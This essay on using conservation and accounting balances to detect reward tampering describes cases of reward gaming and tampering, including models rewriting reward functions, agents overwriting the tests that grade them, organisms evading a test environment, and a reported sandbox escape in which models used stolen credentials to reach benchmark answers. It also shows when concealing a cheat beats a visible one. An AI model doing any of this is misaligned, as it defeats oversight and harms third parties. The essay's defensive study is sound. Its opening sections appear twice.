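# Conservation and Accounting Constraints as a Defense Against Reward Tampering

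## Reward tampering, one-sided counters and balance equations

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system interferes with the process that computes its score, and so gets a high score without doing its task. One possible defense borrows from bookkeeping and physics. Any waste, money or uranium that enters a place must leave it, stay there or turn into something else. If designers build a score from quantities that have to balance in this way, an agent that destroys or hides part of what the score counts should leave a discrepancy in the accounts. How much protection this gives is an open question and depends on how the agent cheats.

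### Rewards, gaming and tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent starts in some state, such as a position on a chessboard, takes an action and moves to a new state. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s) gives each state a number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase total reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) points out that in chess the reward can stay at zero until the game ends and then be −1, 0 or 1 for a loss, draw or win. Most real tasks have no such clear outcome, so designers have to pick something measurable that stands in for what they want, and training then adjusts the policy to increase that measure.

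Researchers use "reward hacking" for the ways this goes wrong, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent scores well on a badly specified reward without interfering with how that reward is computed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells the standard example, a boat-racing agent that circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and losing every race. The score counter worked correctly, but it gave points for hitting targets instead of for winning.

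In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares gaming the reward to a company legally avoiding tax, and tampering with it to a company trying to influence lawmaking.

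Everitt and Hutter split tampering further, by the part of the process that the agent interferes with.

An agent can tamper with the code that computes its reward. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter put an agent in a grid where movable words set the rules, including which objects earn reward. The user wanted diamonds, but the grid held more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks earned reward, and then collected rocks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a more practical version, a coding environment in which a small language model can overwrite the tests that grade it.

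Designers often train the reward function on a user's feedback while the agent is working. The agent can then stop the user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the reward.

In **input tampering**, the code stays intact but receives false information. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera, and a self-driving car that stops driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. They also class input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the agent fools an unchanged reward function. For a defense built on measurements, it makes more sense to count sensors as part of the reward process and call this tampering.

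Agents sometimes tamper with their rewards without being directly trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, discusses a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, in under 1% of trials. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the concern or reduce the rate to zero. The curriculum was artificial and the models are now old, so the experiment shows that models can progress from gaming to tampering but gives little idea of how often they do so today.

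## Reward tampering, one-sided counters and balance equations

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system interferes with the process that computes its score, and so gets a high score without doing its task. One possible defense borrows from bookkeeping and physics. Waste, money and uranium all obey balance rules, under which whatever enters a place must leave it, stay there or turn into something else. If designers build a score from quantities that have to balance, an agent that destroys or hides part of what they count should leave a discrepancy in the accounts. How much protection this gives is an open question and depends on how the agent cheats.

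### Gaming and tampering

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent starts in some state, such as a position on a chessboard, takes an action and moves to a new state. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward function R(s) gives each state a number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase total reward. Everitt and Hutter (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the reward in chess can stay at zero until the end of the game and then be −1, 0 or 1, depending on the result. Most real tasks don't end with such a clear result, so designers have to pick a measurable proxy for what they want, and training then optimizes the proxy.

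Researchers call the ways this goes wrong "reward hacking", which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent scores well on a badly specified reward without interfering with how that reward is computed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells a standard example, in which a boat-racing agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The score counter worked correctly, but it rewarded hitting targets rather than winning races.

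In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the computation of its reward. Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares gaming to a company's legal tax avoidance, and tampering to a company's attempt to influence the legal process itself.

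Everitt and Hutter further divide tampering by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with: its code, its feedback or its inputs. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter demonstrated interference with the code in a grid where movable words set the rules, including which objects earn reward. The user wanted diamonds, but the grid held more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks earned reward, and then collected rocks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a more practical example for language models, a coding environment in which a small model can overwrite the tests that grade it.

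When designers train the reward function on a user's feedback while the agent is running, the agent can stop the user from giving feedback or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the reward. In input tampering, the reward function's code stays intact but receives false information. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera, and a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving. They also class input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the agent leaves the reward function unchanged. For a defense built on measurements, it makes more sense to treat the sensors as part of the reward process and call this tampering.

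Agents have progressed from gaming their rewards to tampering with them without being directly trained to tamper. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models sometimes then rewrote their own reward functions, at a rate below 1%, and neither retraining on non-gaming behavior nor harmlessness training eliminated this behavior. Because the curriculum was artificial and the models are now old, the experiment is better evidence that gaming can lead to tampering than of how often it does so today.

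### One-sided counters

Many gameable rewards are one-sided counters, meaning scores that record one kind of event but not the event that offsets it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a textbook example from Russell and Norvig, in which a vacuum cleaner earns reward for collecting dust and ejects the dust so that it can collect it again. The counter records the dust collected but not the dust ejected, so collecting the same gram ten times earns as much reward as collecting ten different grams.

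The missing entry can also be something non-physical, such as service to legitimate users. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repair smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Without a check on ordinary use, agents stopped the attacker by making a contract reject every call, including those from legitimate customers. The designers now also require that all the historical legitimate transactions still succeed.

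### Stocks, flows and the missing 10 kg

Bookkeeping supplies the vocabulary for putting the missing entry back. A stock is an amount present at a moment, such as the waste on a conveyor belt at noon. A flow is an amount that moves during a period, such as the waste that arrives between noon and one o'clock. The boundary is the line around the system under account, and someone must record every flow across it. The records of stocks and flows together form a ledger. For any period, the balance equation is

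opening stock + inputs + amounts created = closing stock + outputs + amounts consumed.

The residual is the left side of this equation minus the right, calculated from the measured quantities. A positive residual means that, according to the records, something should be present that nobody has found. People who handle valuable material call this amount the unaccounted-for quantity.

A hypothetical sorting robot starts with an empty belt and receives 100 kg of waste. It puts 60 kg into bins, leaves 30 kg on the belt and hides 10 kg under the machine. Its designers deduct 1 point for each kilogram left on the belt, so it scores −30. If it had left the hidden 10 kg on the belt, it would have scored −40. The penalty is a one-sided counter because it registers waste leaving the belt but not where the waste goes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, describes a similar case, in which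 a cleaning robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, and notes that capping the reward does not prevent this.

Suppose the boundary encloses the belt, the robot and the floor beneath them, with the bins outside. The input is 100 kg, the output is 60 kg, and the recorded closing stock is 30 kg. Sorting neither creates nor consumes mass, so the residual of 100 − 60 − 30 = 10 kg lets the designers know that waste is missing, even though no camera points under the machine.

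The inference works because the waste itself always balances. The hidden 10 kg is still inside the boundary, as part of a closing stock that nobody weighed in full. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, make the corresponding point about physical constraints on robots, whose residuals are identically zero in any real environment. A nonzero residual therefore indicates a fault in the records or in the model behind them. They planted fifteen faults in simulators, and the residuals identified the violated constraint in all fifteen when no noise was added to the observations. Real scales are noisy, so the residual is rarely exactly zero even when everyone is honest.

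Raising the charge for visible waste would be a poor substitute. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) works out when a penalty on detected cheating merely replaces overt cheating with concealed cheating. Let d₀ be the probability that a monitor catches an overt cheat, d_K the probability that it catches a concealed one, and c the cost of concealment, in units of the reward. If a detected cheat forfeits its reward, concealment beats overt cheating whenever

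d₀ − d_K > c.

With an added fine φ, the condition becomes (1 + φ)(d₀ − d_K) > c, so a larger fine makes concealment worthwhile at higher values of c. The penalty restores honest effort on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, but on other tasks it risks encouraging concealment.

The same arithmetic applies to the robot, with visible waste taking the place of the overt cheat. The designers always see waste on the belt (d₀ = 1) and never see waste under the machine (d_K = 0), so the robot gains by hiding a kilogram as long as it loses less than 1 point in doing so. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 2 points. A balance instead raises d_K, the chance of catching hidden waste, without anyone having to find the waste, and a designer can then penalize the missing 10 kg too.

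### What a balance can expose

The robot has other ways to improve its score. In each row below, the three weights are what the records show, in kilograms.

| What the robot does | Arrived | Binned | On belt | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves 40 kg in view | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Hides 10 kg under the machine | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | −30 |
| Hides 10 kg and presses on the bin scale | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
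| Hides 10 kg before the intake scale weighs it | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Throws 10 kg into the wrong bin | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Rewrites the code that computes the score | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | any number |

Only simple hiding leaves a residual. Pressing on the scale is input tampering, and it adds a false 10 kg to the bin's reading that offsets the real 10 kg under the machine. Putting material in the wrong bin is plain gaming, and a balance on total mass can't detect it because the total doesn't change. A separate balance for each material could, but only if someone measures what each bin contains. Rewriting the code bypasses the ledger. Feedback tampering would be different, because the robot might persuade a supervisor to write off the 10 kg as evaporated moisture, and the residual would then remain but not affect the reward.

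Evaluating a balanced reward means asking, for each kind of gaming or tampering, which records an agent would have to falsify to keep the residual at zero and whether it can reach all of them. Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents grow more capable, and they look for designs that remove the motive to tamper. A balance is an unusual defense because it leaves that motive in place and changes only how many records an agent has to falsify together.

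That number matters only if some of the records are outside the agent's control. *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark in which agents place purchase orders in business software, provides a small example of this precaution. The agent can type any unit price into an order, so a grader that relied on this price would reward an agent for entering a very low one. The actual grader instead calculates spending by multiplying the quantity by the price in the vendor's offer, and separately checks that the typed price matches.

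If an agent can tamper with every record, agreement among the records is weak evidence that they are accurate. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that subvert several measurements at once. One of its datasets consists of short programs in which a "robber" may take a diamond from a vault, with checks on the shine, hardness and printed description of the contents. In one program, a rock of equal hardness has replaced the diamond, and altered code returns the right shine and description, so all the checks pass.

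Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show that, without some assumption about how far corruption extends, a learner cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt reports from one in which every report is corrupt in a consistent way. If at most q sources are corrupt, the learner can recover the truth from a known safe source, or from more than 2q sources reporting on the same quantity, since most of those must be uncorrupted. The robot's designers have less to work with, because their three scales weigh different things and only one equation relates the readings. They can tell from a residual of 10 kg that something is wrong, but not which reading to doubt.

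### The closest experiment

There is no settled literature on using balances against reward tampering. The method combines ideas from reward design, chemical engineering, nuclear safeguards and auditing. No one appears to have published an experiment in which an agent was trained on a reward that includes a measured residual and then checked for tampering.

The closest work is a small study by Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, which uses a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The agent can raise that count by carrying dirt to the bin, covering dirt with a rug, or picking dirt up and never delivering it. An agent trained only on the sensor's reward covered two patches and delivered none, for a final reading of 23 out of 24. Osei then trained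 another agent with a penalty of 2 for each covering and for ending an episode still holding dirt. That agent also reached 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

Behind the penalty is an exact identity:

gain in sensor reading = dirt delivered + (dirt covered + dirt still in hand).

Dirt that is no longer visible is either in the bin or somewhere it should not be. The proof goes patch by patch and assumes the agent carries at most one unit at a time. If designers could cap the bracketed term at K, the true result could never fall more than K below the sensor's gain.

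The identity is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for the penalty. It used one fixed layout and reported one final run per agent. Half of each training batch for the penalized agent came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, when those demonstrations dropped out of the agent's memory, its performance fell back toward the unpenalized agent's. The published figures are also inconsistent. With four dirty cells and a bin, the sensor starts at 20, so the first agent's final reading of 23 is a gain of three, but the check of the identity lists a gain of two.

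The more important difference from the sorting robot is what the designer can observe. Osei's penalty counts each use of the rug directly, and a designer who has a sensor for that doesn't need a balance equation. The robot's designers have only scales, so they must infer the hidden 10 kg from everything else they weigh.

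## How agents have exploited counters that omit an entry

Osei built the cleaning gridworld so that an agent could hide dirt. Agents in other projects found gaps that the designers had not noticed, in a boat race, in simulated ecosystems and in software tests. These gaps fall into four groups. Some scores reward an event that the agent can undo and repeat. Others leave out an input that the agent can get without penalty, depend on evidence that the agent can destroy, or omit a negative effect that the designers do not measure.

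Many of these agents came from digital evolution rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary program generates many candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, and copies the best with random changes. The fitness function plays the same role as a reward, so a gap in it can be exploited in the same way. Much of the evidence comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. Its 32 anecdotes were selected from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they are good evidence of what optimization can find but not of how often it finds such things.

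### Repeatable events

Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which drops dirt to collect it again, is a thought experiment. Lecture slides from Drake University give the vulnerable score as one point for each square cleaned in a shift, and offer as an alternative one point per clean square at every time step, minus one per move. Dumping dirt lets the agent increase the number of squares cleaned, which is a flow, by cleaning the same squares again, but it lowers the number of clean squares, which is a stock.

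*The Vacuum World*, teaching code for a simulated cleaner, scores a different stock, the dirt inside the machine. It awards 100 points for each piece, and deducts 1 point per step and 1,000 points if the machine doesn't return to where it started. A machine that keeps dropping and collecting the same piece earns points for it only once, and loses a point for every wasted step.

A balance drawn around the floor would also reveal the trick. If the floor starts with 10 g of dirt and ends clean, but the machine reports collecting 100 g, the residual is 10 − 100 = −90 g. A negative residual means more dirt left the floor than the records account for. The designers can then look for the missing entry, which is the dirt the machine put back.

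Measuring a stock instead of a flow does not prevent hiding. The sensor in Osei's gridworld measured a stock, and the agent still hid patches from it under the rug. Covering a patch takes one action on the spot, whereas delivering it takes a pickup, a walk to the bin and a deposit.

The best-known real case of an agent exploiting a repeatable event comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the original experiment. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent instead circled in a lagoon with three targets, timing its turns to hit each one just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored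 on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The score recorded the hits but not the reappearance of the targets. Adding that entry to a ledger would not expose the agent, because every hit was genuine and the ledger would balance. If the lagoon starts with 3 targets, 27 more appear and the boat hits all 30, then 3 + 27 = 30 and the residual is zero. To remove the incentive, designers would have to change what they reward, for example by deducting a point whenever a target reappears, so that hitting it again gains nothing.

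In a related diagnosis, DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. It notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward is given for changes in a number assigned to each state, so an agent can't gain net reward just by returning to where it was. A reward without this property let a simulated bicycle earn reward by riding in circles, and a similar flaw led factories to produce the greenhouse gas HFC-23 to collect payment for destroying it.

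OpenAI proposed different remedies for the boat: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate the agent's behavior, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. These replace or supplement the counter instead of repairing it. In its post, OpenAI reported no test of them on the boat and warned that a reward inferred from other games could also be wrong. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might conclude that doing so is minor in a game where the stakes are higher.

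### Free inputs

Some agents draw on a resource whose use is not counted against them. *How machine learning systems sometimes surprise us* (2018) retells a popular example from the researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of AI mishaps. In one simulation, giving birth took no energy, so a species evolved that mostly sat still and mated to produce children that it could eat.

The original account is more complicated. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes the simulation, PolyWorld, as a flat world of organisms with small neural networks for brains. The organisms spend energy on everything they do, including neural activity, and regain it by eating. Food grows around the world, and dead organisms also become food. Once a population can sustain itself, survival is the only score.

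In early versions of Yaeger's PolyWorld simulation, parents did not have to give any of their own energy to their offspring. Each birth therefore added new energy to the world, which other organisms could get by killing and eating the newborn. Yaeger named the organisms that lived this way "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate each other. Yaeger fixed this by making each parent donate a share of its remaining energy, so that the child started with the sum of the two donations. After that, the behavior appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved poorly tended to gather.

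When Yaeger removed the food that dead organisms leave behind, indolent cannibals still evolved, and Yaeger concluded that the chief benefit of their way of life was having mates nearby. Taking energy from parents for each birth also makes frequent mating drain their energy, which may be why the repair worked as well as it did. But the repair couldn't eliminate the behavior, because staying together still kept mates nearby.

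An energy balance would have detected the original fault. If a child is born with 40 units of energy that its parents never gave up, the world contains 40 units more than the records explain, and the residual is −40. PolyWorld can in fact display a check of this kind, which plots

(food energy in − food energy out) / (food energy in + food energy out).

In a world that conserves energy, this ratio should settle at zero.

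Karl Sims met two versions of the same problem while evolving virtual creatures made of connected blocks, as Lehman and colleagues recount. To get creatures that walked, Sims scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep going. Their height gave them potential energy at the start of every trial, which the score did not account for. A body whose center of mass drops by a height h can reach a speed of up to √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On Earth, a drop of 1 meter can produce a speed of up to 4.4 meters per second without any muscular effort.

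Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the test began. The simulation ran with friction and muscles switched off until the center of mass stopped sinking, so no creature started the test with height it could exploit by falling.

An energy balance would not have flagged the falling creatures, because all the potential energy they lost became motion and heat, leaving a residual of zero. But the balance also records where the energy came from, so a designer could have used it to reward only movement powered by muscles.

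Peter Krcah's later attempts to evolve jumping creatures lacked that distinction. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that stood still. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times higher, again without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Both scores counted height that came from the shape of the body without subtracting it.

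The second problem that Sims met was a fault in the simulated physics. Sims's swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator used the Euler method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. The errors depend heavily on how fast things move. For a simple spring oscillating at angular frequency ω, with time steps of length Δt, the Euler method multiplies the energy at every step by

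1 + (ωΔt)².

When ωΔt is 0.01, the spring gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps. A spring that oscillates ten times faster gains about 170% over the same number of steps. Sims switched to a method that estimates its error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

An energy balance is well suited to catching this exploit, because the creature's motion contains more energy than its muscles supplied and no other entry accounts for the difference. The same is true of an exploit that appeared when Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in simulation. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed the cells back out, and the energy of those pushes let the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers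 raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on ground contact and changed how the simulator chose its time steps. The exploit comes close to tampering, since a robot's body determined how accurately the simulator measured its performance.

A conservation check does not help if it tracks the wrong quantity. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of the forces between them. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. Counting the atoms would not have caught this error, because every atom was still there. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

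For a language model, the input that a counter omits can be the answer itself. In 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. The company had reduced the models' usual refusals to assist with cyberattacks. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, used substantial compute to look for a way out of the isolated test environment instead of working on the exercise. They gained unrestricted internet access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software OpenAI used for package downloads. They then used stolen credentials and several more vulnerabilities to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached the benchmark's solutions in Hugging Face's database.

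A score that counts solved exercises doesn't record where the solutions came from. A log of all data crossing the boundary could supply the missing entry, but a natural place to keep it is the download software, which the models had already compromised.

### Destroyed evidence

GenProg repairs faulty software by making random edits to a program and favoring the variants that pass the most tests. In one project, the tests compared each variant's output with correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues report that one variant had deleted the stored files. With no correct output to compare against, the test function gave perfect scores to that variant and all the other variants.

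The variant tampered with its reward, since it changed the inputs the tests used to compute its score. Counting the files would reveal the tampering. If ten files existed before the run and none exist afterwards, and nobody authorized a deletion, ten are unaccounted for. But a count would not reveal a variant that overwrote the correct output with its own. To detect that, the designers would have to compare the files' contents with a copy that the program can't access.

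GenProg also passed tests without changing them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A balance is easy to write here by subtracting the number of items in the output from the number in the input, so if five numbers go in and none come out, the residual is five.

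Counting alone would still accept a program that returned the number 1 five times. The designers could prevent this by keeping a separate balance for each value, so that every number must appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. These balances and the check on order fully define a correct sort, so no wrong output could pass. Most tasks have no set of balances that fully defines success.

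Programs can delete functions as well as data. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes a mistake GenProg made early in its development, when repairing a small web server. A flaw in how the server handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data, let attackers take it over. The developers supplied five tests of normal behavior, and GenProg removed POST handling entirely. When they added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. The language-model agents in *CyberChainBench* likewise repaired smart contracts by removing functionality.

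Checking that a ledger of requests balances would not catch these repairs. Every request is either served or refused, so the totals agree even if the program refuses them all. The designers would need separate accounts for legitimate requests and attacks, and would have to know which account each request belongs in.

They would also have to decide how much a loss matters. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test using 130,000 past web requests and 12,000 past requests to PHP, a language for building websites. One GenProg repair closed a security hole but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. The share of PHP requests whose results differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. The loss would have shown up in a ledger of functions, but barely in a ledger of requests served.

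Counting results also gives limited protection to the tests themselves. If a coding agent faces a suite of 40 tests, the numbers passed, failed and skipped should add up to 40. Deleting a failing test would lower the total to 39, but rewriting it so that it always passes would leave the total at 40. A count would therefore miss the test overwriting that is possible in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*.

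Weimer recommends asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. The advice about crashes came from experience with GenProg, whose testing code interpreted exit codes differently from PHP's testing code. GenProg produced a program that always crashed, which registered as a pass. Tests that only look for something bad are especially weak. If a test passes any output that lacks a certain error message, a program that prints nothing will pass.

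Numerical overflow can also erase an entry. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favored low mechanical stress. Evolution quickly produced solutions that seemed nearly perfect. They applied forces too large for the memory set aside to store them, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. A momentum balance would have exposed this, because the braking force, added up over time, must equal the momentum the aircraft loses. If a 10,000 kg aircraft stops from 60 meters per second and the recorded force is zero throughout, 600,000 kg·m/s is missing from the account.

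### Costs outside the measured boundary

An agent may leave all the evidence in place and shift its resource use to something nobody measures. To stop programs from running out of control, researchers limited how much processor time GenProg's variants could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. These programs performed no computation while asleep, so they stayed within the limit but never finished.

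The missing entry is waiting time, and a simple identity supplies it for a program that does one thing at a time:

elapsed time = computing time + waiting time.

If a program has run for an hour but used only one second of processor time, it has spent the other 3,599 seconds waiting. Ordinary programs also wait for a disk or a network, so designers would need to set a limit on waiting time rather than expect it to be zero. They would also need a clock that the agent can't influence, since agents that write programs for graphics chips have falsified timings.

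Other variants caused problems for the surrounding system. Weimer describes programs that claimed memory endlessly until the operating system began killing processes at random, sometimes including GenProg itself. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers ran the programs, sent a warning about spam. The tests covered only what a program did with its inputs, so these side effects did not affect its score. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers eventually got working repairs in the cases they describe by revising the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviors. That meant finding each omission after a program had exploited it.

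Some of the resources a design uses have no balance equation. Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses, and the result performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably the best possible. One of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. The design met every formal specification because the specifications did not limit thickness. No conservation law relates image quality to the amount of glass in the lenses, so there is no residual to compute. The designers would have had to think of limiting the glass themselves.

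Agents can also move their behavior to a time or place where nobody is measuring. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop reproducing during the test.

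Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the population itself, comparing each organism with its ancestors and eliminating any that would have outpaced them. Because this measurement covered the organisms' whole lives, they had no unmeasured period in which to reproduce faster.

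## Rewards that cancel around a loop

Designers can keep an agent from gaining reward by repeating an event if they penalize it whenever it undoes the event. In 1999, researchers worked out the exact form of this penalty and proved that it never changes which policy is best. That makes it the most secure of the balancing methods, but it protects only against loops. An agent that hides dirt and leaves it hidden never completes a loop, so it never receives the penalty.

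### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 meters away. To speed up learning, they gave the agent extra reward for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, quote Randløv and Alstrøm's account that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

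Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each meter it gets closer to the goal. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 meters brings it 60 meters closer on one half of the lap and takes it 60 meters farther away on the other half, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, while 17 laps earn 1,020. If the designers also deduct a point for each meter of retreat, a lap earns 60 − 60 = 0.

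### The potential function

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ(s), which assigns a number to each state. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns the usual task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

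Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a point earned one step later counts as 0.9, and one earned two steps later counts as 0.81.

Over three steps, the discounted total of the extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call this kind of cancellation telescoping, and after n steps it leaves

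γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent runs forever with γ < 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and the extra reward totals −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the extra reward shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

Klassen (2016) proves the theorem one state at a time in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Adding F lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by exactly Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. The same shift applies under any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

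Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who wants to use such a reward therefore has to know more about the environment. The paper traces several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

### A loop with numbers

Klassen's slides include a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions are in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and gains 100 for entering the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every forward move between positions.

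A round trip from the first position to the fourth and back now has three forward moves worth 2 points each and three backward moves worth −1 each, for a net gain of 3 points. The agent can therefore always score higher by making another round trip before it enters the goal.

To fix this, the designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal a potential of 9, and sets γ to 1. A forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals 6 − 12 = −6, the same as six moves without any bonus.

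| Route from the first position | Task reward only | With a bonus for forward moves | With the potential function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 91 | 109 | 100 |
| Ten round trips, then the goal | 37 | 136 | 46 |

The potential function adds 9 points to every route, which is the goal's potential minus that of the first position.

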